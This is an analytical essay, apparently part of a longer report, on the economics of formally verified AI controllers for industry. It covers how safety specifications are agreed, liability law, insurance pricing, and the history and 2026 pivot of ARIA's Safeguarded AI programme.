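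Their basic rule for protecting minorities gives a group blocking power in proportion to its size. Suppose 30% of voters live in Hill and there are ten possible orders of disconnection. Hill's voters can block an order if all of them find it unacceptable and all of them prefer more than 70% of the ten to it. If they agree on their ranking and find their two worst options unacceptable, they can block both, however everyone else votes. Dong and colleagues favour a variant that makes it harder for a minority to block an option many people approve of. Both rules require every voter to rank the options and mark the point below which they are unacceptable. The experiments used existing data on elections and moral judgements, so the rules haven't been tested on voters who could gain by answering falsely.

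It may take less work to look for something everyone can accept. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) concerns how to ask just enough questions to find a lottery over the options that everybody accepts, or to show that none exists. A rota that cuts off each district in turn works much like such a lottery. The method assumes that people answer truthfully, though Hill's example shows that they can gain by lying.

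Choosing a rule is a decision about values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that majority support, equal weighting and helping the worst-off person first express different priorities. Whoever sets a safety limit should therefore be identified. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a deliberative council with expert advisers could decide how much weight each group's preferences receive, and that people should decide collectively whether to use AI for a given purpose at all. This would make the result more legitimate, but the operator would have to wait for another round of decisions before it had a specification.

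### Is it enough to rule out harm?

Dalrymple hoped to avoid most of this argument. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that people can specify what an AI must not do, well enough to prevent catastrophe, without specifying everything they value. (Deontic means concerned with duties and prohibitions.) He gave the example that protecting a listener's hearing doesn't require a theory of good music, because keeping the sound below 80 decibels is enough.

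The technical version uses features of a finite course of events in the world model, each scored at zero or below. The hypothesis is that people can find a set of features they understand, that humanity will very probably survive if every score stays near zero, and that keeping the scores there is feasible with available technology. Dalrymple hoped to build the features on a mathematical account of boundaries that an AI would have to leave intact, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. Such a rule would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

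The hypothesis looks right for much of industry. The cold store's specification needed only one sentence about temperature, and nobody had to define a good frozen-food business. A learned controller can pursue profit without a proof that it does so well, because the operator can measure profit every month. Grids, reactors and chemical plants already have limits on frequency, pressure and temperature that experts wrote long before anyone proposed learned controllers.

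Even the loudness limit in the music example depends on how long people are exposed and how many injuries are acceptable. In 1998 the American occupational health institute NIOSH estimated that about 1% of workers exposed to 80 decibels over a 40-year career would suffer significant hearing loss as a result, compared with about 8% at 85 decibels. The harm formula has a similar gap because it doesn't specify a period.

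A more serious objection is that sometimes every available action harms someone. When a grid runs short of power, no controller can prevent all harm, so the specification has to say which harm is worse. The same problem arises with a drug that helps most patients and injures a few. Forbidding harm is much easier than describing a good life, but only when all the prohibitions can be satisfied at once.

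The list of prohibitions may also be incomplete. Dalrymple thought it could be adequate for a few weeks at a time, until people found something better. In their account of his plan, Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on a partial list for decades would be risky if the system had great influence over the world. The risk seems much smaller for a compressor, which can cause only a few kinds of harm.

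### What a second site can reuse

Physical limits are easy to reuse. Every frozen-food warehouse in a chain can use the same −18 °C, and the billion-hour target applies to each new design of large airliner. Formal specifications can also be reused where a public standard already exists. Lahiri reports that AI agents helped turn the written standards for 20 network message formats into formal specifications, from which a tool generated provably correct code. Anyone who handles the same messages can use the result.

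An agreement between one pair of districts doesn't transfer to the next, which will have different factories, different fallbacks and perhaps a different view of what is fair. A second operator could reuse the questionnaire and the bargaining software but would have to ask the questions again. In the earlier company example, adapting an existing model and proof for £3m brought the break-even saving down to about 0.28% of the operating bill. If each site also needed £3m of new negotiation, the break-even saving would be about 0.36%.

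Reuse also depends on the second site's regulator trusting the first site's proof, and the first operator may not want to reveal the details that would persuade the regulator. Dalrymple's programme funds researchers at the University of Birmingham and the German security institute CISPA to work on ways of checking an AI's safety without exposing private information. Keeping the specification itself secret would be harder to defend, because the people at risk could not see what the operator had agreed to on their behalf.

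## Do liability rules and insurance prices reward proof?

Even a controller with an agreed specification will sometimes cause harm. If the operator pays for that harm, a proof that prevents accidents saves it money. If the victims bear their own losses, they get the saving, and the operator has little financial reason to buy the proof. Courts can make the operator pay, and insurers can charge less to operators that have a proof, but both have to be able to tell what difference the proof makes.

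### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for an accident only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. In the earlier company example, a verified controller cut the yearly chance of a £50m accident from 1% to 0.1%. Suppose all of that harm falls on outsiders.

| Rule | Expected yearly payment without the proof | With the proof | Value of the proof to the company |
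|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and the old controller counts as reasonable care | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Negligence, and only a proven controller counts as reasonable care | £0.5m | £0 | £0.5m |
| Strict liability | £0.5m | £0.05m | £0.45m |
| Strict liability, but the company can pay at most £10m | £0.1m | £0.01m | £0.09m |

Under negligence rules, the reward for a proof can therefore be large or nothing, depending on where the court sets the standard. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The full model and proof in the example cost about £2.9m a year, which includes £1m of upkeep and the initial £15m spread over ten years at 5%. They prevent £0.45m of expected harm a year, so a court using Hand's test would excuse a company that did without them. If AI cut the cost below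 £0.45m a year, the same court could find that company negligent with no change in the law.

Strict liability has a steadier effect, but only up to what the company can pay. Suppose a worse accident would cost £5bn, and a proof would cut its yearly probability from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The proof would prevent £4.5m of expected harm a year, which is more than the proof costs. But a company with £500m of assets would go bankrupt after such an accident, so the proof would save it only £0.45m a year, too little to justify buying it.

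Compulsory insurance could solve this if insurers sold enough cover and charged for the full risk. Where they don't, governments sometimes cap liability or promise to pay losses above the insured amount, as many do for nuclear accidents. Either arrangement reduces the reward for preventing the largest accidents.

Sometimes the operator bears little legal liability. After the British power cut of August 2019, two generators and a distribution company agreed to pay £10.5m into Ofgem's redress fund. The system operator paid nothing, although it is the company that would run a learned dispatch controller.

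### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product. A company that develops a controller for its own use is also a manufacturer. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work.

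| Harm from a defective controller | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A robot injures a warehouse worker | Yes |
| A family falls ill after eating thawed food | Yes |
| A supermarket loses £2m of frozen stock | No |
| A factory loses a day's output in a power cut | No |

Many of the industrial losses that a verified controller might prevent are like the last two. Contracts and ordinary negligence law decide who pays for them, and contracts between companies usually limit the amount.

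A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider whether the product can keep learning. If the product is meant to prevent damage, as a shield or a monitor probably is, they also have to consider any failure to do so. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival's proof wouldn't by itself make an unproven controller defective.

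The rules of evidence may matter more for formal verification than the definition of a defect. Once a claim looks plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. It must also presume one if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. An opaque neural network is a good example of such complexity. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption, and a certificate would be useful evidence.

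Manufacturers have narrower defences for software than for ordinary goods. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product, but not if the defect comes from software it still controls or from a missing safety update. A hacker's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes either, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Proofs like those on DARPA's helicopter would therefore have some value.

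Another defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It would seldom excuse a wrong setting in a world model, since someone could have checked the setting against the plant. A claimant might argue that a defect was discoverable if an existing verification tool would have found it. That argument would give manufacturers a reason to run such tools even if they never sold a certificate.

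Countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and until a country does so, victims there generally can't use it against a company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished by August. It also reports that Finland excludes the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it. Germany published its law in October, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can order suppliers and regulators to disclose evidence too. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

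In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

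Italy has adopted some of the same ideas. Its Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, lets courts order disclosure of an AI system's logs and risk documents. Where the AI Act was breached, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm. Victims can also sue the insurer directly. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* adds that conformity with the AI Act, even with a certificate, doesn't by itself exclude liability. A mathematical certificate is a different document, but an Italian court is unlikely to treat it as a complete defence either.

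### Britain and California

Britain's clearest rules on AI-controlled machines cover vehicles. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim even if no one proves fault, and can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The insurer may refuse to pay a policyholder who made prohibited changes to the software or didn't install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

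This arrangement suits proof better than negligence does. The insurer pays for nearly every accident of a given model, so it can compare models and charge less for a safer one. To do that, it needs the vehicle's data. In September 2026, Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still listed access to that data among the main unsettled questions for insurers.

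The Act also has a gap, because a vehicle is "driving itself" only if nobody needs to monitor it. Uber and the British company Wayve began offering self-driving taxis in London on 3 September 2026, with a safety driver in each. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) suggests that the strict rule probably doesn't cover these taxis because of the driver, which would leave victims to claim in negligence or product liability. A verified controller with a human supervisor would raise the same question.

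For most other AI systems, Britain relies on negligence, contract and a 1987 defective-products law written with physical goods in mind. In October 2026, the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation proposed extending that law to software and AI, with a presumption of defect when evidence is exceptionally hard to get. The Commission expects to make final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on them.

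In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California passed its 2025 law on the most advanced AI models only after giving up liability provisions. In September 2026 the state adopted laws regulating AI auditors. Audits remain voluntary, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says that under one of these laws an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm. This is the closest any of these places comes to a legal reward for independent assurance. An ordinary audit of a company's controls could earn that reward, so a company would have little reason to pay for a formal proof instead.

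### The certificate in court

If the food in the cold store thawed, the certificate and the temperature records would be strong evidence of care in a negligence case, and would also help to find the cause. If the records show that the room warmed by 0.5 °C in ten minutes, the controller behaved as proved, and the fault lies with the jammed door or with whoever assumed the door would never jam.

The same documents could help a claimant. A specification that allows a one-in-10,000 chance of injury is a written record that the company accepted that risk. The claimant can also use the list of assumptions to look for failures. If the proof depends on checking the sensors every month and nobody checked them in March, the company has broken its own rule. An operator with no formal model leaves much vaguer records.

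A court can decide that a specification was too weak, so a certificate doesn't settle what the standard should be. It may still set a standard for other companies. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried them, but the court refused to let the industry set its own standard of care. Many American states also judge a product's design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. A verified controller on sale at a modest price could be that alternative. Under the European directive, its existence alone wouldn't be enough to make a competing product defective.

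The British government is writing the safety standard for automated vehicles itself. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the draft safety principles rest on observable driving behaviour instead of numerical targets, so a proof that a car collides less than once in a million hours would not show that it is considerate towards cyclists. Clinch and Chamberlayne note in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that officials may later use the principles to assess collisions as well, so a standard for approval could influence judgements after an accident.

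### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Many insurers are excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wordings for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims from a company's general liability policy. A neural network that sets valves probably isn't generative AI, but an insurer might argue that the exclusion applies if a language model wrote the code.

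The insurer Berkley has an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Wording this broad would exclude claims involving a verified controller as well as an unverified one. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* points out that courts read ambiguous exclusions against the insurer, so some AI exclusions may be weaker than they look.

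Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies. Many have nonetheless lost the AI cover they had. Her company aims to supply underwriters with the evidence to price AI risk, so she benefits from the gap she describes, but the new policy wordings support her account.

Some insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50m. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that AI developers want billions of dollars of cover, and quotes the head of the insurer Testudo as saying that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A grid operator would also struggle to find enough cover. British customers value lost power at £17,000 per MWh, so a ten-hour blackout of a region using 5 GW would cost £850m.

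Insurers often price these policies by running simulated tests to see how often the AI makes mistakes. No insurer appears to advertise a discount for a formally verified system.

### Why a proof is hard to price

Insurers prefer to cover losses that happen by chance, can be estimated and have a maximum size. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies criteria like these to AI, building on a list that Baruch Berliner drew up in 1982. A proof doesn't give the insurer the estimate it most needs, which is the probability that the world model is wrong.

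This also limits what the seller of a certificate can usefully promise. A warranty that pays out if the controller breaks its specification within the model costs the seller almost nothing, because the proof rules that out. The operator wants a warranty against errors in the model itself, and a seller would need a lot of confidence and capital to offer one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that the ability to insure outcomes will become more valuable as AI does more work, which seems likely if only because so few companies can provide it.

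Claims experience would eventually show whether verified plants are safer, but it accumulates slowly. If ordinary plants have a 1% chance of an accident each year, an insurer needs about 300 accident-free plant-years from verified plants to be 95% confident that they are safer. A hundred similar plants could supply this in three years. A single national grid could not supply it in any useful time, so its insurer would have to rely on the engineers' judgment.

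One mistake in a shared formal model could also cause accidents at every site that relies on it. Insurers call this accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, proposes research on this risk and gives reliance on a few AI developers as an example. Reliance on a shared library of inverter models would be another.

The same plan recommends detailed standards that auditors can check, with technical tests repeated as AI systems change. It also points out that insurers can't enforce an exclusion for a supplier's model failure without logs that show what happened. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes deriving the quantities an insurance contract needs directly from an agent's recorded behaviour. Verified controllers fit these proposals well because their monitors already record every departure from the model, though an insurer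 might value those records more than the proof.

Some legal scholars expect insurers to become private regulators. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that AI premiums could depend on specific safety practices, as cyber-insurance premiums came to depend on security controls. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is more cautious. It accepts that insurers will struggle to price a particular company's technology, but argues that premiums can still discourage companies from doing too much of a dangerous activity. That would be a bad outcome for formal verification, because a flat surcharge on every learned controller would reduce their use without giving anyone a reason to verify one.

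### A precedent from fire insurance

Insurers have rewarded safer equipment before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* takes the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule as its model. The Insurance Services Office uses this schedule to grade local fire protection, and insurers can use the grade to help set property premiums without inspecting the fire service themselves.

The early history of factory insurance is less encouraging. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island textile mill owner, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had reduced his mill's fire risk. The insurer refused because it charged all mills about the same. Allen and other mill owners then set up a company to insure one another. It admitted only well-protected mills and inspected them. The owners' premiums fell, and the company's successor, FM, still tests and certifies fire equipment.

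Operators of verified controllers could do the same, but the mill owners had some advantages. Mills burned often enough for the savings to show within a few years, an inspector could see whether a mill had a water pump, and there were many mills of similar design. Two hundred cold stores might form a large enough group of similar sites, but two national grids probably couldn't.

### The largest possible premium saving

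An upper limit on the saving is easy to calculate:

Largest yearly saving = expected insured loss × reduction × loading

The reduction is the share of expected losses that the proof prevents. The loading is the premium the insurer charges for each £1 of expected claims, which covers its expenses, capital and profit.

Suppose the company in the earlier example has £2m of expected insured losses a year from all causes, including fire and flood. The £50m accident that the controller could cause accounts for £0.5m of this. The proof prevents 90% of that £0.5m, which cuts total expected losses by 22.5%. With a loading of 1.5, the premium is £3m, so the proof saves the company at most 22.5% of that, or about £0.68m a year.

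| What the company buys | Up-front cost | Yearly upkeep | Total cost per year over ten years | Largest premium saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own full model and proof | £15m | £1m | £2.94m | £0.68m |
| A proof adapted from a similar site | £3m | £1m | £1.39m | £0.68m |
| A shield with a narrow model | £2m | £0.2m | £0.46m | £0.68m |

The premium saving covers less than a quarter of the cost of a full proof. To cover all of it, the £50m accident would have to happen about once every 23 years without the proof, which is too often to treat as only an insurance matter. Only the shield's premium saving covers its cost, and it would not if the insurer passed on only half of the benefit.

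An insurer might charge much more for a rare and poorly understood risk. At a loading of 3, the largest saving doubles to £1.35m, almost enough to pay for the adapted proof. The reward is therefore greatest when insurers worry about AI but accept that the proof reduces the risk. At present, they mostly worry without accepting this.

The saving also overlaps with the £0.45m a year of avoided losses in the earlier accounts. An insured company pays a premium instead of bearing the accident losses itself, so insurance adds only about £0.23m to the value of the proof. Even so, the full £0.68m can make a marginal project profitable. The project that lost £3.4m at a 0.5% saving would instead gain about £1.8m.

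If the company couldn't insure a learned controller without a proof, and the controller brought a 1% saving, the proof would be worth up to £5m a year. But the company would choose the cheapest evidence that the insurer accepts, and the insurers who cover AI today accept tests.

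## What happened to the main attempt to demonstrate the payoff?

ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple founded, set out in 2024 to get a verified controller into use, but dropped the plan in early 2026 before anyone had built one. An insurer or a plant manager would learn most from such a controller running a real operation for a year, with its savings measured against the old system.

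### The plan of August 2024

The applications strand of Dalrymple's programme aimed to challenge the claim that guaranteed-safe AI would be worth no more to the economy than mainstream AI. ARIA wanted systems that would perform better and be more robust than existing operations. Its stretch goal was for an operator to be using one in practice by 2028.

ARIA expected a field suitable for an early demonstration to meet seven criteria:

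- Engineers can pose the same problem at several sizes, from simple to complex.
- Scientists broadly understand the field and can measure what matters in it.
- Small differences in starting conditions don't swamp the predictions.
- Unreliability is a serious barrier to using AI there.
- The data have no systemic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
- Successful deployment across the field would be worth billions of pounds.
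- Operators already have some way of handling the problem, however costly or approximate, which gives a new controller something to beat.

These criteria favour fields where the approach is most likely to work. Failure there would therefore have been strong evidence against the commercial case, though we could have learned little about other industries from a success.

The first phase offered £5.4m for pilots lasting 12 to 15 months. ARIA invited product developers and operators, and wanted the operators to help establish how well their current methods worked. In the second phase, two to four full-time teams could each expect between £2m and £4m to build a proof of concept and then a deployable product. The 2024 call lists the second-phase budget as £8.4m in one place and £8.2m in another. Together, the two phases would have used less than a quarter of the programme's budget.

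The design had a weakness, because the claim under challenge is about mainstream AI but the teams planned to compare their systems with existing operations. Beating existing operations is enough if operators refuse to use mainstream AI at all, and the criterion about unreliability was a way to find such operators. But they might change their minds as mainstream AI improves, and a verified controller could then beat existing operations and still earn less than an uncertified rival. Dalrymple's thesis did call for a comparison with uncertified alternatives, though he would have accepted one in simulation.

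### Nine pilots

The first phase had nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Their subjects included electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the grid (SAGEflex), another energy problem (SAINTES), radio networks (Net AI), medicine supply chains (SAILS), biological drugs (the University of Birmingham with AstraZeneca) and automated business processes (a second Oxford team).

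SAGEflex is a good example of the commercial argument ARIA wanted to test. Britain's grid will have to coordinate millions of small devices, which the Oxford researchers think is too complex for central control. They proposed multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn to make local decisions that work well together. Thomas Morstyn, who leads the project, called the lack of rigorous safeguards "the fundamental gap for industry adoption". His opinion is weak evidence by itself because his grant was meant to address that gap. The second phase could have tested his claim. If a company that manages home batteries had received a guarantee and still declined the controller, something other than the lack of safeguards would have been holding it back.

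The other Oxford team, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, planned to use PRISM, which calculates the probability of an event in a model of a random process, to check AI that runs business processes.

### The £18m award

ARIA planned to give the second-phase teams AI tools from a separate machine-learning strand. In April 2025, ARIA (2025) offered grants to up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. That June, it invited bids for a single £18m award. Bidders had to be British non-profits with strong security and at least £3.6m in outside funding. The winner would develop AI that could write world models, reason about them, check plans for safety and train controllers.

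Under the June call from Dalrymple's programme, ARIA would choose two to four application areas in July 2026, and the teams would deliver either deployable products or real pilot deployments by the end of 2027. Other teams would finish the modelling and proof software in August or September 2027. The application teams could have worked with prototypes before then, but they would have had only three or four months with the finished tools. Even on schedule, the programme would probably have ended before any operator had a full year of savings to report.

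ARIA stopped the £18m competition that autumn. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Results on tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had also exceeded his expectations. He now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive in general-purpose models anyway.

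Near the application deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues he would probably not choose a winner. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed. The £18m went into the modelling and proof tools.

The industrial test was still possible after the award was stopped. If general-purpose models could soon write world models and search for proofs, the application teams no longer needed a specialised laboratory to do this. For a few months after the interview, the second phase could still have gone ahead.

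### The cancelled second phase

In early 2026, Dalrymple's programme announced that it would not hold the second competition for physical operations. ARIA said it had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that would be far less risky than a general-purpose chat service. It said AI had since advanced faster than it had projected, disproving its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can be used for both good and harm.

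This reason makes sense only given the programme's original strategy. Dalrymple imagined a secure facility that would contain the most capable AI and use it to produce narrower, verified systems for industry. If developers were still holding back their most dangerous models, a profitable example could have shown them how to earn money without giving everyone access. Once they had released such models, the example could no longer influence that decision.

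ARIA let the pilots run to their scheduled end and said it was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. It moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity, where it thought the need for guaranteed tools was most urgent.

Nora Ammann, who had helped to shape the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director that spring, and he stayed on as a technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), he had led the programme for almost three years, and ARIA's directors typically have three-year appointments with a possible two-year extension. His departure then is therefore weak evidence that the programme had disappointed anyone.

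In May 2026, Ammann set out the new direction in a second thesis for Dalrymple's programme, which would now concentrate on making society more resilient. She attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and to her view that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely".

| Step | ARIA's plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning organisation | Choose a winner in late 2025 | ARIA stopped the competition |
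| First-phase pilots | Finish by the end of March 2026 | ARIA let them finish and considered a few extensions |
| Second-phase funding | Decide in early 2026 | ARIA cancelled the competition |
| Application areas | Choose two to four in July 2026 | ARIA chose cybersecurity instead |
| Products or pilot deployments | Deliver by the end of 2027 | ARIA now expects verified software and hardware |

### What the reasons say about the payoff

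None of ARIA's reasons is a finding that verified controllers earn too little.

Faster AI progress helps the commercial case by making proofs cheaper, as the xv6 project showed, but it may also hurt the case by making uncertified controllers good enough that operators see less need for a proof. ARIA hasn't published a measurement of either effect in a physical operation. The wide availability of risky models weakens the argument that verified AI could replace general access, but it doesn't change the costs of a factory manager who wants to cut steam use. A failure to reach international consensus makes a truce between AI developers less likely, but it doesn't change what a grid operator would save.

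The timing also suggests that poor results didn't decide the matter. When ARIA cancelled the second phase, the pilots were still running, and they were meant to study customers and draft models, not to produce savings. But ARIA had been reviewing their progress every quarter, and it would presumably have found them harder to abandon if several teams had found operators eager to pay. The cancellation may therefore be slight evidence that the commercial case was not overwhelming. It is stronger evidence that ARIA saw a better use for its money.

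The programme therefore never ran its planned test, in which each second-phase team would have built a verified controller with the programme's tools, measured it against an operator's baseline and asked the operator to keep using it. ARIA did not choose any teams for that phase. The cost of taking one application from a first model to a deployed product also remains unknown, although ARIA had been prepared to spend roughly £2m to £4m per team.

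### Why cybersecurity is a different test

In 2024, ARIA left verified software out of the applications call because it thought the AI community already saw such software as possible and valuable, and its mission is to change what people think is possible or valuable. It planned a separate call for verified software. Two years later, verified software was the programme's main demonstration.

In the November interview, Dalrymple explained the switch by saying that he expected AI to change society sooner than he had thought, and that results come faster in information technology than in physical industries. His leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which used to communicate over dedicated wires and now often use the internet.

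A grid operator could still be a customer under this plan, but a verified firewall would only help it avoid losses, while the cancelled projects were also supposed to cut its operating costs. A successful firewall would show that AI can make useful proofs affordable, and perhaps that operators will pay for them. It could not show whether a learned controller saves money on dispatch, because a firewall doesn't make dispatch decisions.

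By 23 November 2026, ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects and given them £22m, more than two and a half times the budget of the cancelled second phase. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Applications had therefore become a larger part of the programme, but ARIA had set aside only the £5.4m for the pilots, about 9% of the total, specifically for physical operations.

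### What came of the pilots

In late November 2026, ARIA's programme page still listed no savings for any pilot. It still listed extensions as under consideration and named no team that had received one. The Birmingham project's listed end date of November 2027 might reflect an extension or just a longer contract.

SAILS has at least led to more work. HASH, the company that ran it, reported in May 2026 that it was leading several projects with industrial partners for Dalrymple's programme, on supply chains and manufacturing in chemicals and biopharma. It also runs the programme's research on how people and AI write and check formal models together. HASH continues to invest in AI that builds world models, although the new thesis puts less emphasis on that as a separate research area. A published trial with one of HASH's industrial partners would now be the most likely source of the missing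 evidence, but HASH would be reporting on its own product.

### What ARIA still claims

The new thesis keeps the original commercial prediction. Ammann writes that when society can't check what AI produces, it suffers security incidents and misses out on useful applications that people don't trust enough to adopt. She puts the benefits of AI decision support and control in critical fields, such as grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design, at hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

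This figure is compatible with the "billions of pounds" of 2024, which was a total. For example, a gain of £300m a year for ten years is worth about £2.3bn today at a 5% discount rate. But the thesis gives no calculation for its figure and cites no results from the pilots. On the earlier estimates for Britain's balancing bill, a better controller would be worth between £39m and £155m a year, so grid balancing in Britain would probably not reach hundreds of millions by itself.

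Like the 2024 call, the new thesis covers decision support as well as automatic control. A planning tool that gave checkable guarantees with its recommendations would therefore count as a success even if people still made the decisions. Such a tool should be easier to sell to a cautious control room than an automatic controller, though people could also review an uncertified tool's recommendations before acting on them.

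The programme still lists physical operations as work for later, when its tools are more mature. Ammann asks whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027. A call that year would leave little time, because the programme is due to end in December 2027. The cybersecurity call allowed about 15 weeks between its opening and the start of the first projects. At that pace, teams answering a call in January 2027 could start in mid-April and would have about eight and a half months. ARIA gave the first pilots longer than that just to study their customers and draft their models.
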